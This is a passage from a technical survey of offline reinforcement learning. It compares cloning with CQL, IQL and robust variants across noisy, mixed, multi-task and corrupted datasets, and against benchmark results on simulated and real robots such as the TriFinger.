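The guarantee requires that, for some threshold b, any state-action pair that takes up at least b/H of the optimal policy's time make up at least b of the log. With H = 100 and b = 0.001, a movement that the optimal policy makes once in 100,000 steps must appear at least once per 1,000 log entries on average. Kumar and colleagues describe this condition as weaker than earlier work's requirement that the log cover everything, but it is still demanding, and a log from the optimal policy itself could easily fail it. If the condition holds, the bound grows with √H, while the bound for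 cloning expert data grows with H. Making a task 100 times longer therefore raises the first bound tenfold and the second a hundredfold. The √H describes only how the loss scales. It doesn't guarantee performance on any particular task, because no attempt can lose more than 1 in this setting.

The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. For three simulated robot-arm tasks, the noisy data came from a scripted expert with added noise and included its failed attempts. The table gives success rates in percent for datasets of equal size. "Tuned" means CQL with its networks adjusted using only the log.

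| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open and grasp | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 | 92.4 |
| close, open and grasp | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 | 90.3 |
| pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 | 85.7 |

CQL's success rate on the last task rose from 23.5 to 85.7 percent when noisy data replaced the expert data, so most of the gain came from the data. CQL's lead over cloning was larger on the 80-step task at the bottom (71 points) than on the 40-step task at the top (59 points), as the theory predicts for longer tasks. CQL with noisy data also beat cloning with expert data by a wide margin on seven Atari games, which can last 27,000 steps.

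However, untuned CQL lost to cloning on two of the three arm tasks, and the results on human demonstrations were close even after tuning. With a simulated hand, tuned CQL beat cloning at hammering (78.1 to 71.0) but lost at opening doors (79.1 to 86.3), and neither method ever moved the ball to its target. In a large ant maze with expert data, cloning succeeded 4.8 percent of the time and CQL never did. The group set out to find cases where offline learning should win, and acknowledges that cases where cloning should win also need study.

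Researchers have since continued to disagree about which method is better. In their 2024 study of bottlenecks, Park and colleagues cite results in which collecting more expert data and cloning it beat offline reinforcement learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. It also describes an improvement to cloning in which the policy predicts a short chunk of actions at once, leaving fewer points at which errors can compound.

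### Diluting an expert with random actions

The noisy expert still attempted the task. A harsher test mixes expert data with data from a policy that acts at random. D4RL includes such mixtures for its walking robots, and they produced CQL's most striking results in 2020. The table gives Kumar and colleagues' normalised scores, with BEAR as an example of a policy constraint.

| Random and expert data mixed | Cloning | BEAR | CQL |
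|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1.3 | 24.6 | 92.5 |
| Hopper | 10.1 | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| Walker2d | 0.7 | 1.9 | 91.1 |

On pure expert data, by contrast, cloning scored 107.0 on HalfCheetah and CQL scored 104.8, so the random half of the mixture caused the clone's failure. The likely reason is that the expert and random policies start each attempt in similar positions, where the log contains as many random actions as expert ones, so a clone that blends them never builds up speed.

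A year later, Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built five datasets each for HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Every dataset had a million samples, and the share of random data ranged from 50 to 90 percent. CQL's performance fell as that share rose.

The two findings are compatible because CQL can be far better than cloning on every mixture and still get worse as the expert's share shrinks. The 92.5 comes from comparing CQL with cloning on a single mixture, while the later experiment compares CQL with itself across five. One would expect CQL to get worse in this way because of its penalty. In a state where both policies act, the expert's action might fall from half of the records to a tenth, and in the grip example from the previous section, a drop of that size nearly halved the use of the better grip.

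The experiment does not isolate that cause, though. Every dataset had a million samples, so the number of expert samples fell from 500,000 to 100,000 as their share fell. Some of the decline could come from having less expert data.

Zhang and colleagues responded by grouping similar records into clusters, training more often on the small clusters, and using a less pessimistic version of CQL's penalty. They report better results than earlier methods on most of their tasks. But rare records are not always good, so in a log that is 90 percent expert data, the same rule would give extra weight to the mistakes.

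A related problem is that a policy constraint can keep the policy from reaching the best action even when the Q-values are right. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* includes a one-step test in which the best action is (0, 0) and the 10,000 logged actions scatter around (2, 2). TD3+BC settled between the two. If the value term and the cloning term were squared distances with equal weight, the policy would stop at (1, 1). Collecting more data from the same operator would not change this, because the average logged action would still be (2, 2).

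### Data from related tasks

Random actions are an obvious contaminant. It is more surprising that competent data can do harm, if it comes from a different task.

Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots on different objectives, such as standing, walking and running, and kept a tenth of the data from each training run. They then merged the datasets and recalculated every reward for one target task. AWAC, a method that trains its policy by weighted cloning, could teach a humanoid to stand from the standing, walking or running data alone. When AWAC trained on all three together, the humanoid hardly ever stood up, even though each dataset had been sufficient by itself.

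The top two rows of the table show the same effect across four robots. In this study, a score of 100 on each robot means matching the best attempt in the dataset, so the maximum total is about 400. TD3 is TD3+BC without its cloning penalty.

| Data and networks | IQL | AWAC | TD3+BC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| target task only, small networks | 360.3 | 355.5 | 326.7 | 184.4 |
| all tasks, small networks | 284.8 | 276.4 | 276.2 | 239.8 |
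| all tasks, large networks | 373.0 | 355.9 | 370.2 | 202.5 |
| all tasks, large networks, five critics | 373.6 | 367.3 | 373.1 | 207.6 |

The extra data hurt all three offline methods but helped TD3. TD3 needs broad data because nothing else keeps it from overestimating the value of actions missing from the dataset. The harm was greatest on the humanoid, where IQL's score fell from 74.8 to 26.1.

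Cetin and colleagues tested four explanations, each with its own remedy, in more than 50,000 training runs.

- The methods may be *too conservative*, because they hold a policy that should stand close to data about running. The remedy was to draw 50 actions from the finished policy and take the one with the highest Q-value. With large networks and five critics, this raised AWAC's score on the four-legged robot from 86.7 to 95.6, but lowered it on the humanoid from 88.3 to 78.6.
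- The *networks may be too small*. The usual ones have two layers of 256 units and must now represent running as well as standing. The larger policy network had five layers of 1,024 units, and the critic three layers of 256.
- The *critics may be overestimating*, which five critics in place of two should reduce. This gave a small gain.
- *Weighted cloning may be too erratic*, since a few heavily weighted records dominate each batch. Drawing records in proportion to their weights avoids this, but did no better than AWAC.

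Simply using larger networks removed nearly all of the loss, a problem that had prompted several new algorithms. The size of the experiment makes this result hard to dismiss. However, the group chose each method's settings by running the policies in the simulator, which someone with only logged data cannot do. The larger networks also did not help plain TD3, whose score fell.

In the same paper, Cetin and colleagues also tested diluted expert data, using six D4RL mixtures in which nine out of ten trajectories are random. Hong and co-authors had earlier handled these mixtures by training more often on high-return trajectories. With that reweighting, the six scores totaled 478.1 for IQL and 474.6 for TD3+BC. Cetin and colleagues used larger networks without reweighting and concluded that it is unnecessary. Their best total for IQL, 500.5, supports this, but their best for TD3+BC was only 326.5,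 so the conclusion seems too broad.

These mixtures also bear on the question the five-dataset experiment left open. On the HalfCheetah mixture with expert data, IQL with reweighting scored 91.3, so expert data in a tenth of the trajectories was enough for that method. CQL with the same reweighting scored 45.8.

### Breadth against quality

Experiments that vary data quality and breadth separately mostly suggest that collecting only clean expert recordings is unwise, even though irrelevant data can hurt.

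In 2024, Park and colleagues added different amounts of noise to an expert's actions while recording. More noise makes each action worse but takes the robot to more states. They trained IQL on the results in an ant maze and on pen-twirling with a simulated hand, and performance generally improved with broader coverage, despite the worse actions. They advise favouring coverage over optimal behaviour, particularly around the states a good policy would visit. That qualification probably explains most of the apparent conflict with the humanoid result. Noise around an expert's path fills in states the policy is likely to reach by accident, while recordings of running contain little information about standing still.

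The benefit also depends on how training turns values into a policy. In the same study, weighted cloning did badly on the exploratory walker data. It also did worse than the constrained gradient on a simulated cheetah, scoring 78 against 131. Exploratory data comes from policies that seek novelty rather than pursue a task, so the logged actions are rarely the best ones.

Methods without pessimism have the greatest need for data that covers many actions. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) found that deep Q-learning did poorly on high-quality data with narrow coverage and improved substantially once the dataset had to include a wide range of actions. CQL learned from the good trajectories in both cases and gained little from the extra coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) advises against collecting data with either a fully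 random or a deterministic policy. A random policy tries every action but only in the states it reaches by chance, while a deterministic policy shows only one action per state, so the learner can't compare it with alternatives.

Two newer studies measured breadth as the number of distinct state-action pairs in the log and quality as the average return. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which concerns very large groups of interacting agents, found that breadth predicted performance well. Quality was a weaker predictor, except for purely expert or purely random data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) trained a factory job scheduler on random schedules and also found that breadth mattered more than quality. It attributes this to two features of scheduling: every step earns a reward tied exactly to the final objective, and all attempts have the same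 length. A robot that gets one reward at the end of a long task has neither advantage. The paper also cautions that counting distinct pairs does not show whether they lie near the states a good policy needs.

### Stitching on OGBench

The ant mazes in D4RL were for years the standard evidence that a method could stitch, but according to Park and colleagues, who built OGBench, they do not really test it. OGBench uses *goal stitching*, in which the policy must reach a goal that no single recording connects to its starting point. A policy may need to do this even if every recording is flawless. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) points out that each recording in the "stitch" data covers at most four blocks of the maze, while the route to a goal in the largest maze can be 30 blocks long.

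The table gives success rates in percent for a four-legged robot. Every policy receives the goal as an input. Contrastive RL estimates the value of the logged behaviour and improves on that behaviour once. HIQL is a version of IQL with a two-level policy.

| Maze and data | Cloning | IQL | Contrastive RL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium, full journeys | 29 | 71 | 95 | 96 |
| medium, short segments | 45 | 29 | 53 | 94 |
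| medium, near-aimless wandering | 2 | 13 | 3 | 37 |
| large, full journeys | 24 | 34 | 83 | 91 |
| large, short segments | 3 | 7 | 11 | 67 |
| large, near-aimless wandering | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the large maze, contrastive RL drops from 83 to 11 percent when the journeys are cut into segments. The example of the maze with the exit would suggest this result, since one round of improvement cannot carry value across many joins between segments. HIQL loses much less there, but in the giant maze it falls from 65 to 2 percent.

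A value function does not guarantee stitching. Cloning beat IQL 45 to 29 on the medium maze's short segments, and 67 to 2 when the policies saw only camera images. Perhaps a clone that receives the goal as an input can head in roughly the right direction even when the goal is farther away than any it trained on.

Almost every method failed on the wandering data despite its broad coverage, so the advice to put coverage first has limits. Wibault and colleagues argue that policies without a hierarchy struggle wherever the log contains only poor actions, because their constraints pull them towards those actions.

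On the benchmark's "play" data for the robot arm, IQL did far better than cloning. With one cube, IQL succeeded 68 percent of the time and cloning 6 percent. On the smallest button puzzle, IQL succeeded 95 percent of the time and cloning 2 percent. But with three cubes to arrange, IQL succeeded only 3 percent of the time, and with four, none of the six methods in the benchmark succeeded.

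## What corrupted records do to each method

Even the worst logs in the previous section accurately recorded what the robots did. If a sensor fault, a careless labeller or a storage error corrupts the entries, Q-learning trains on events that never happened. The damage depends on which of the four items in an entry is wrong, and a method that tolerates one kind of error can fail completely on another.

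### One false entry at a time

In the glass task, the correct target for lowering the gripper is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

If a faulty sensor reports a reward of 1, the target rises to 1.9. The full error enters the target, and bootstrapping passes 90 percent of it back to the approach.

If the log gives the wrong *next state*, the target is computed for the wrong situation. Suppose the camera wrongly places the fingers beside the glass, in a position worth 0.2. The target falls to 0.18, which would be correct if the movement had ended there. The false position may even be one that no robot could occupy. The critic then has to extrapolate to an unfamiliar state, which doesn't happen when every logged next state is real.

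When the log records the wrong *action*, offline RL credits the reward to something the operator didn't do. If the operator grips gently but the log shows a hard squeeze, the hard squeeze gets the reward of 1. Pessimism offers little protection because the squeeze appears in the data, and a clone will copy it too.

A wrong *observation*, a false record of the robot's state, harms any network that takes it as input. The critic learns a correct value, and the policy a correct movement, for the wrong position. If the software builds its entries from stored trajectories, each state is also the next state of the entry before it, so one bad camera frame spoils two updates. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) corrupt data in this form in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*.

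### Which errors average out

More data removes an error only if the mistakes cancel in the quantity the network is fitting. If a reward sensor reads 0.5 too high as often as it reads 0.5 too low, the average target is still correct, so the error shrinks as the log grows. But if the sensor always reads 0.5 too high when the gripper is empty, the critic will learn the wrong values however long the log is.

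Even symmetric errors in the recorded next state often don't cancel out. Suppose a centred gripper has a value of 1, and a gripper two centimetres off to either side has a value of 0.2. If half the entries record a centred gripper as two centimetres off, equally often to the left and right, the average next value is 0.6. The fitted value of the lowering movement then converges to 0.54 instead of 0.9, and a larger log only brings it closer to 0.54.

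Noise in an observation weakens the connection between what the policy sees and what it should do. Suppose a gripper is x centimetres off its path and the right response is to move it by −x. Noise spread evenly over plus or minus one standard deviation of the true offsets has a third of their variance. If it affects 30 percent of the readings, it raises the variance of the readings by a tenth, and a straight-line fit has a slope of −1/1.1, or about −0.91, instead of −1. The policy then corrects only 91 percent of each offset, however much data it is trained on.

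Symmetric errors in the recorded actions average out when a policy is cloned with squared error, because the action is what the policy learns to predict. A critic takes the action as an input, so the same errors make its value estimates for good and bad grips more alike.

### Altering three entries in ten

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, measured these effects on the medium-replay logs of three simulated walking robots. They altered 30 percent of the entries, one field at a time, and tested the resulting policies in an uncorrupted simulator. They added uniform noise of up to one standard deviation to states, actions and next states. They replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30, because offline methods tend to tolerate smaller random reward errors.

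The table shows their normalised scores, averaged over the three robots. EDAC and MSG are critic ensembles, and RIQL is the group's modified version of IQL.

| Corrupted field | Cloning | EDAC | MSG | CQL | IQL | RIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| observation | 21.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 23.7 | 33.5 | 39.4 |
| action | 25.7 | 77.1 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| reward | 23.8 | 15.2 | 20.3 | 57.6 | 59.1 | 70.5 |
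| next state | 23.8 | 0.7 | 7.2 | 9.9 | 18.6 | 57.6 |
| average drop from clean data | 0.4% | 68.5% | 61.5% | 42.3% | 31.2% | 17.0% |

The ensembles did very badly, but not with every kind of corruption. EDAC had the best score of all when only the actions were corrupted, but was barely better than random behaviour when the observations or next states were. On the walker, corrupting just 10 percent of the entries in any field except the action badly hurt both ensembles.

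The reward test is milder than it sounds because the false rewards average 0, so each entry's expected reward is 70 percent of its true reward. This shrinks all the values by the same factor and doesn't change which action is best. A learner only has to average out the noise, which CQL and IQL evidently could.

To find out why IQL was robust, Yang and colleagues tested altered versions of it on logs with errors in all four fields. When they kept its value learning but trained the policy by gradient ascent on the Q-function, performance fell to nearly zero. Removing the expectile did much less harm. They conclude that weighted cloning protects IQL because it uses the damaged values only to weight logged actions. However, the variant that failed had no cloning penalty, so we can't tell from this test how TD3+BC, which combines the gradient with such a penalty, would perform.

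IQL is weakest when next states are corrupted. Each target contains V(s′), but IQL fits V only at the current state s in each entry. Yang and colleagues corrupted current and next states independently, so V had to extrapolate to altered next states it had never trained on.

### Why cloning is robust and still weak

Cloning's 0.4 percent is weak evidence of resilience, because half of the tests could not have affected it. A clone uses neither the reward nor the next state, so its scores in those two rows are its scores on clean data. In the other two tests, it lost about 10 percent with false observations and gained about 8 percent with false actions, which nearly cancel. The gain is probably due to chance.

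A clone also tends to score lower to begin with, and a percentage drop is a poor measure of a method that already fails. The clone averaged 23.7 on these logs, while IQL averaged 43.6 on corrupted data. On logs that were half expert data, the clone came much closer to IQL, scoring 69.3 against 81.5, and beat CQL, which scored 64.2. In four ant mazes with 20 percent of the entries altered, the clone scored 0 in every test.

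### Making IQL more robust

RIQL makes three changes to IQL, all of them cheap. Training takes about 6 percent longer.

The first is to rescale every state variable to the same mean and spread. This makes little difference on clean data but helped in most of the corrupted settings.

The second deals with extreme targets. Yang and colleagues found that false next states gave the targets a *heavy-tailed* distribution, in which a few are enormously far from the rest. Squared error gives those few most of the influence. RIQL uses the *Huber loss* instead, which for an error x is

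x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

Under the Huber loss, an error's effect on the estimate stops growing once the error exceeds the threshold δ. Suppose nine entries for the lowering movement have a target of 0.9 and a tenth has a target of −20. Minimising squared error gives their average, −1.19. Minimising the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 0.79, and would give the same value if the bad target were −2,000. The group's proof that this recovers the right values assumes that the errors in the targets average to zero, but the example of the off-centre gripper above shows that they may not.

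RIQL's third change is to train three or five critics and use a chosen quantile of their estimates, such as the second lowest of five, instead of the lower of two. Taking the lower of two reduces the weight of corrupted entries, on which critics tend to disagree. But with heavy-tailed targets, it also lowers the values round after round until they are hugely negative.

Together, these changes raised the average score from 43.6 to 60.0, and most of the gain came from the next-state tests. In the ant mazes, RIQL scored 34.5 and IQL 19.4. The Huber loss contributed the most. But the group tuned the threshold, quantile and number of critics separately for each robot and each corrupted field. An engineer with a suspect log may not know which field is wrong and can't test the settings in a clean simulator, so 60.0 is probably optimistic.

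### Small logs and sequence models

RIQL's advantage depends on having plenty of data. Xu and colleagues kept only 10 percent of the walking trajectories and 1 percent of those from a simulated hand, added three kitchen logs, and again corrupted 30 percent. Across 27 tests with random errors, RIQL averaged 29.3, slightly below cloning at 31.1, and CQL averaged 3.8. An unmodified Decision Transformer given the last 20 steps averaged 45.1. On the full walking logs in the 2023 study, RIQL beat the Decision Transformer, 60.0 to 46.0.

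A history of recent steps makes a single false observation matter less, and without bootstrapping, an error doesn't spread from one target to the next. Xu and colleagues raised the average further, to 57.8, with three additions. They randomly drop parts of the network's internal signals during training, so that it can't rely on any one of them. They weight each entry by exp(−β × error²), where the error is the distance between the predicted and logged values. With β = 1, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives 0.02. Finally, when the error for an action or reward is far outside the usual range, they replace the logged value with the model's prediction.

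The weighting helped the most, but it doesn't distinguish false actions from true ones that are rare. If 1 percent of the operators used a better grip, their entries would also have large errors, and the method might delete the most useful behaviour in the log.

### Repairing the log first

In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) removed exactly the entries they had corrupted, which is the ideal case for discarding bad data. Performance still did not fully recover, especially on small logs, and the sequence models stopped working because the removals left gaps in their trajectories.

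Their own method repairs corrupted entries instead. It trains a diffusion model on a version of the log with so much added noise that true and false entries look nearly alike, which keeps the model from memorising the false ones. This model uses the steps before and after each entry to estimate how much noise the entry contains, and flags the noisiest entries. A second diffusion model, trained on the remaining entries, then rewrites the flagged ones. Any offline method can use the repaired log.

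The table gives average scores on twelve logs with random errors in 30 percent of the entries. RDT is the modified Decision Transformer.

| Corruption | IQL | RIQL | Decision Transformer | RDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| observations | 24.9 | 24.7 | 45.0 | 51.9 |
| observations, repaired | 37.4 | 40.2 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| observations, actions and rewards | 19.0 | 22.9 | 32.7 | 51.8 |
| observations, actions and rewards, repaired | 34.0 | 37.0 | 41.0 | 55.7 |

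Plain IQL trained on a repaired log scored more than 10 points higher than RIQL trained on an unrepaired one. RDT gained much less from the repair, presumably because it already corrects some of the errors.

The repair compares each entry with its neighbours in time, and the experiments altered randomly chosen entries. If a camera slips on its mount and shifts every later reading by the same five centimetres, each entry still agrees with its neighbours, so there may be nothing to flag. The other experiments also used random errors, so they don't test this kind of fault either.

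### Errors in every field at once

*Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces TRACER, which tries to measure how doubtful each entry is. TRACER learns a probability distribution over each action's return instead of a single Q-value, and treats the logged states, actions and rewards as noisy evidence about that distribution. Corrupted entries tend to produce wider distributions. TRACER measures the width by the distribution's *entropy* and divides the entry's training loss by the exponential of the entropy, so an entropy higher by 1 cuts the entry's weight to 37 percent of what it would otherwise be.

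When only one field is corrupted at a time, TRACER does only slightly better than RIQL, scoring 61.1 against 60.0 under random errors. With all four fields corrupted, and scores averaged over random and deliberate errors, TRACER scored 24.5, RIQL 20.3, IQL 18.3 and cloning 16.0. TRACER's relative gain over RIQL is larger here, but all four policies are poor. If errors affect 30 percent of each field independently, only 24 percent of entries (0.7⁴) are correct in all four fields.

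Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, keep the loss function but change the optimiser. The new optimiser looks for network weights around which small changes barely affect the loss, on the theory that false data create narrow solutions that generalise badly. They report consistent improvements for both IQL and RIQL. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) extends the tests to robots that keep practising after offline training, with the new data corrupted as well. Practice may not correct a false value if the same faulty sensor reports the results.

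### Deliberate poisoning

Someone who can edit a log may choose the most harmful changes. In the 2023 study, Yang and colleagues also altered 30 percent of the entries in ways designed to mislead. IQL's average score was 33.1, down from 43.6 with random errors, while RIQL's fell only from 60.0 to 56.2. Cloning lost about half its score when the actions were false, dropping to 11.6, because the errors now shared a consistent direction and no longer cancelled out.

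The hostile version of the reward test reversed the sign of the altered rewards. IQL scored 57.8, almost the same as with random rewards. This is because reversing 30 percent of the rewards reduces the average to 40 percent of its true value, which leaves the best action unchanged. A real attacker would not spread the changes so evenly.

### The loss that no algorithm can avoid

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what happens when the attacker can replace any fraction ε of the entries with anything at all. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in d known features. In a small problem with a table of values, d is just the number of state-action pairs. In the worst case, every algorithm loses return on the order of

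d × H × ε

where H is the number of steps in an attempt.

The proof uses the state-action pair that appears least often in the log. With 20 pairs, the rarest makes up at most 5 percent of the log, so an attacker who controls 1 percent of the log can alter at least a fifth of that pair's entries. Suppose the rarest pair is a firm grip with an average logged reward of 0.6, and another grip is known to earn 0.5. The log may be accurate, or the attacker may have changed a fifth of the firm grip's rewards from 0 to 1, in which case its true average is 0.4. The data would look the same in both cases, so whichever grip the learner picks, it earns 0.1 less than it could have in one of them. Over H similar steps, that loss adds up to 0.1 × H.

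With 100 pairs, an attacker who controls 1 percent of the log may be able to rewrite every entry for the rarest pair. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the number of entries the attacker can change grows with the log. The result holds even if the attacker changes only rewards, and even if the learner chose beforehand how often to sample each pair. Supervised learning is less affected, because it has robust methods whose error does not grow with d.

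Zhang and colleagues also give algorithms that come fairly close to this limit. They replace the regression in each round of fitted Q iteration with one that resists outliers. If the log covers all the features, the remaining error includes a term proportional to ε/ξ that does not depend on the number of log entries. Here ξ measures coverage in the least-covered direction and is at most 1/d.

The guarantee that Yang and colleagues derived for IQL in 2023 seems more reassuring at first. The part of its error caused by corruption is at most

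2R / (1 − γ)² × √(Mζ / N)

where R is the largest reward, M a coverage coefficient, ζ the total amount of corruption and N the number of entries. The error vanishes if ζ grows more slowly than N. But when the same fraction of entries is false in every batch of data, ζ grows as fast as N and the bound stays where it is. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 20,000 × R, so the theorem can't explain the scores in the tests.

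### Not knowing how much is false

If the log covers everything, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm works even if ε is unknown. With partial coverage, it needs a pessimistic penalty whose size depends on ε, and they prove that no algorithm can work in this case unless ε is known.

Suppose the firm grip makes up 1 percent of the log and is recorded as succeeding every time, while the gentle grip makes up the other 99 percent and is recorded as succeeding half the time. If the log is clean, the firm grip is the better choice. If 1 percent of the records are false, every firm grip may have failed. A learner that knew 1 percent of the records might be false could choose the gentle grip and still succeed about half the time. But a learner meant to find the best policy from a large clean log has to trust the data and choose the firm grip, so it will fail every time if the firm-grip records are the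 false ones.

An arm that could practise would learn how well a firm grip works by trying it several times, even if 1 percent of the new rewards were also false. The attacker has an advantage offline because the log contains few firm grips, and practice removes that advantage by adding more. False data can still harm online learning. The online algorithm that Zhang and colleagues cite as tolerating an unknown, constant share of false data needs a helper policy that already explores well.

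The example also helps justify CQL's penalty on rare actions, which doesn't shrink as the log grows. If one percent of the entries may be false, ten thousand records of successful firm grips are no more trustworthy than a hundred.

### When only a few features matter

A loss that grows with d is discouraging for modern networks, which may use more features than there are trajectories in the log. Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, assume that only s of the d features affect rewards and transitions, although the learner doesn't know which. An attacker may corrupt a fraction ε of whole trajectories, and the log has to cover only one good policy. With enough data, the loss is then at most on the order of

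H³ × √(κsε)

where κ is a coverage coefficient. The comparable bound from 2021 has d in place of s. With 10,000 features of which ten matter, the new bound is about 32 times smaller.

The usual form of pessimism fails in this setting, even on clean data. Fitted Q iteration picks the best action after computing the values, so it has to subtract a penalty large enough to avoid overestimating any of them. Without knowing which features matter, it must assume the worst set of features separately for each state and action, which makes the penalties so large that the guarantee is useless. An actor-critic method fixes a policy first, so its critic only has to avoid overestimating that policy's total return from the starting state, which requires far less pessimism.

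Tran and colleagues ran no experiments. Their better bound relies on a regression method that is too slow for large problems. Using a faster method changes √ε in the bound to the fourth root of ε, which makes the bound about three times larger at ε = 0.01. Even with the faster method, the critic has to search over small sets of features, and nobody knows how to do that efficiently without assuming more about the log.

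## Results on physical robots

Errors in a physical robot's log are rarely scattered at random, unlike those in the simulated corruption tests. A slow camera or a worn joint can affect every entry.

### What a real log adds

*Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) describes several differences between real and simulated data. Real sensor readings are noisy and sometimes wrong, and they arrive late and at different rates. On the robot in the study, the software sends the motors a command every 20 milliseconds, but the cameras update the object's position only every 100 milliseconds, and each update is already 100 to 200 milliseconds old. If the object moves at 20 centimetres per second, even a fresh reading is 2 to 4 centimetres behind. Collecting more data does not correct this error, because the delay affects every recorded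 position.

Commands can also take effect late, or the hardware may round them to the nearest value it accepts. The log then pairs the requested action with the result of a slightly different one.

A robot changes over time. As its battery drains, the same command produces less torque. Heat alters the motors and sensors, wear alters the friction in the joints, and dust alters the camera images. The same action can therefore have different effects in morning and afternoon recordings, and a learner that isn't given the time or the battery level will treat the difference as random. Robots of the same model also differ from one another. Simulators model contact poorly, especially with soft materials, and most manipulation depends on contact.

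Human operators add a further problem when they act on something the robot does not record. Suppose half the glasses are wet, which the operator can see but the robot's camera cannot detect. The operator grips dry glasses firmly and never drops one. On wet glasses, where a firm grip always fails, the operator grips gently and succeeds 70 percent of the time. The log does not show which glasses were wet, so Q-learning assigns a higher value to a firm grip for every glass. The resulting policy fails on every wet glass and succeeds half the time overall, compared with 85 percent for the operator. More recordings from the same operator would only reinforce this error, even though every entry in the log is accurate.

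### Pushing and lifting a cube

Gürtler and colleagues used the TriFinger, a robot with three jointed fingers spaced evenly around a bowl-shaped arena. In the *push* task, the robot must move a cube to within 2 centimetres of a target on the floor. In the *lift* task, it must pick the cube up and hold it at a target position in the air, within 22 degrees of a target orientation. Lifting is much harder because the robot may have to flip the cube first, and dropping it often loses all progress.

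The group recorded the data for both tasks using expert policies, not human demonstrations. It trained these policies by trial and error in a simulator, varying friction and other physical properties so that they would work on real hardware. It then tried policies from 20 training runs on the real system and used the best to record data on six robots. Each pushing dataset holds 16 hours of data (2.8 million log entries), and each lifting dataset holds 20 hours (3.6 million). Although the offline learners did no trial and error themselves, their data came from a policy that had done a great deal of it in simulation.

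There were four kinds of log. The *expert* log contained only the final policy's attempts. In the *weak and expert* log, half the attempts came from a weaker policy with noise added to its actions. The *half-expert* log contained only the expert half of that log, to separate the effect of adding bad attempts from the effect of having fewer good ones. The *mixed* log came from policies saved at many points during training.

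The table gives success rates in percent, including those of the attempts in each log. CRR, like AWAC, is a form of weighted cloning. For lifting, the learners used settings tuned on simulated data.

| Task and log | Attempts in the log | Cloning | CRR | AWAC | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| push, simulated, expert | 95 | 83 | 94 | 92 | 3 | 88 |
| push, real, expert | 92 | 74 | 87 | 80 | 54 | 75 |
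| push, real, half-expert | 92 | 66 | 78 | 76 | 48 | 70 |
| push, real, weak and expert | 51 | 48 | 84 | 69 | 14 | 68 |
| lift, simulated, expert | 87 | 80 | 84 | 84 | 1 | 80 |
| lift, real, expert | 66 | 28 | 54 | 31 | 0 | 48 |
| lift, real, half-expert | 68 | 25 | 37 | 36 | 1 | 30 |
| lift, real, weak and expert | 40 | 9 | 29 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| lift, real, mixed | 42 | 0 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Offline reinforcement learning worked well for pushing. When trained on the real-robot log of mixed weak and expert data, in which about half the attempts failed, CRR succeeded 84 percent of the time and behavioral cloning 48 percent.

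On the lifting task in simulation, the best methods came within 3 percentage points of the expert. On hardware, the expert succeeded only 66 percent of the time, and the best method in the table was 12 points below that. Behavioral cloning fell from 80 percent in simulation to 28 percent on hardware.

Bad attempts also hurt performance in the lifting task. Adding the weaker policy's attempts to the half-expert log cut IQL's success rate from 30 to 15 percent and AWAC's from 36 to 12 percent, even though all the expert attempts remained. Gürtler and colleagues conclude that these methods still behave much like cloning. CQL had done very well on D4RL's mixtures of random and expert data, but it hardly ever lifted the cube successfully, even after considerable tuning.

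Sensor noise does not seem to explain most of the gap between simulation and hardware. When the group recorded new simulated data with up to twice the noise measured on the robot, success fell only slowly as the noise increased. The simulator already included the delays, so they suspect the gap comes from details of contact that it leaves out, such as the soft fingertips and the bending of the robot's limbs. If so, adding noise to simulated logs is a poor substitute for testing on a robot. Differences between individual robots mattered less, since the policies did about as well on a robot that had contributed no data.

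The real expert log for lifting may be good enough to train a better policy than any method found. The cube reached the target pose at some point in 87 percent of the logged attempts but was still there at the end in only 66 percent. Gürtler and colleagues see this as an opportunity for stitching. They also suggest giving the policy a memory, because the log does not record how fast the cube is moving.

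### What the competition winners did

*Real Robot Challenge 2022* (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023) reports on a public competition that used the same robots. Each team trained separate policies for pushing and lifting from an expert log and from a log that was half weak and half expert data. The rules prohibited combining logs or adding data.

Teams could, however, send policies to the robots and get back a score and a video. They submitted 1,660 jobs of about four minutes each, or roughly 110 robot hours, which is more than the 72 hours in the four logs combined. Training was offline, but the teams had plenty of real feedback for choosing between policies, which a company with one robot and a fixed log would not have.

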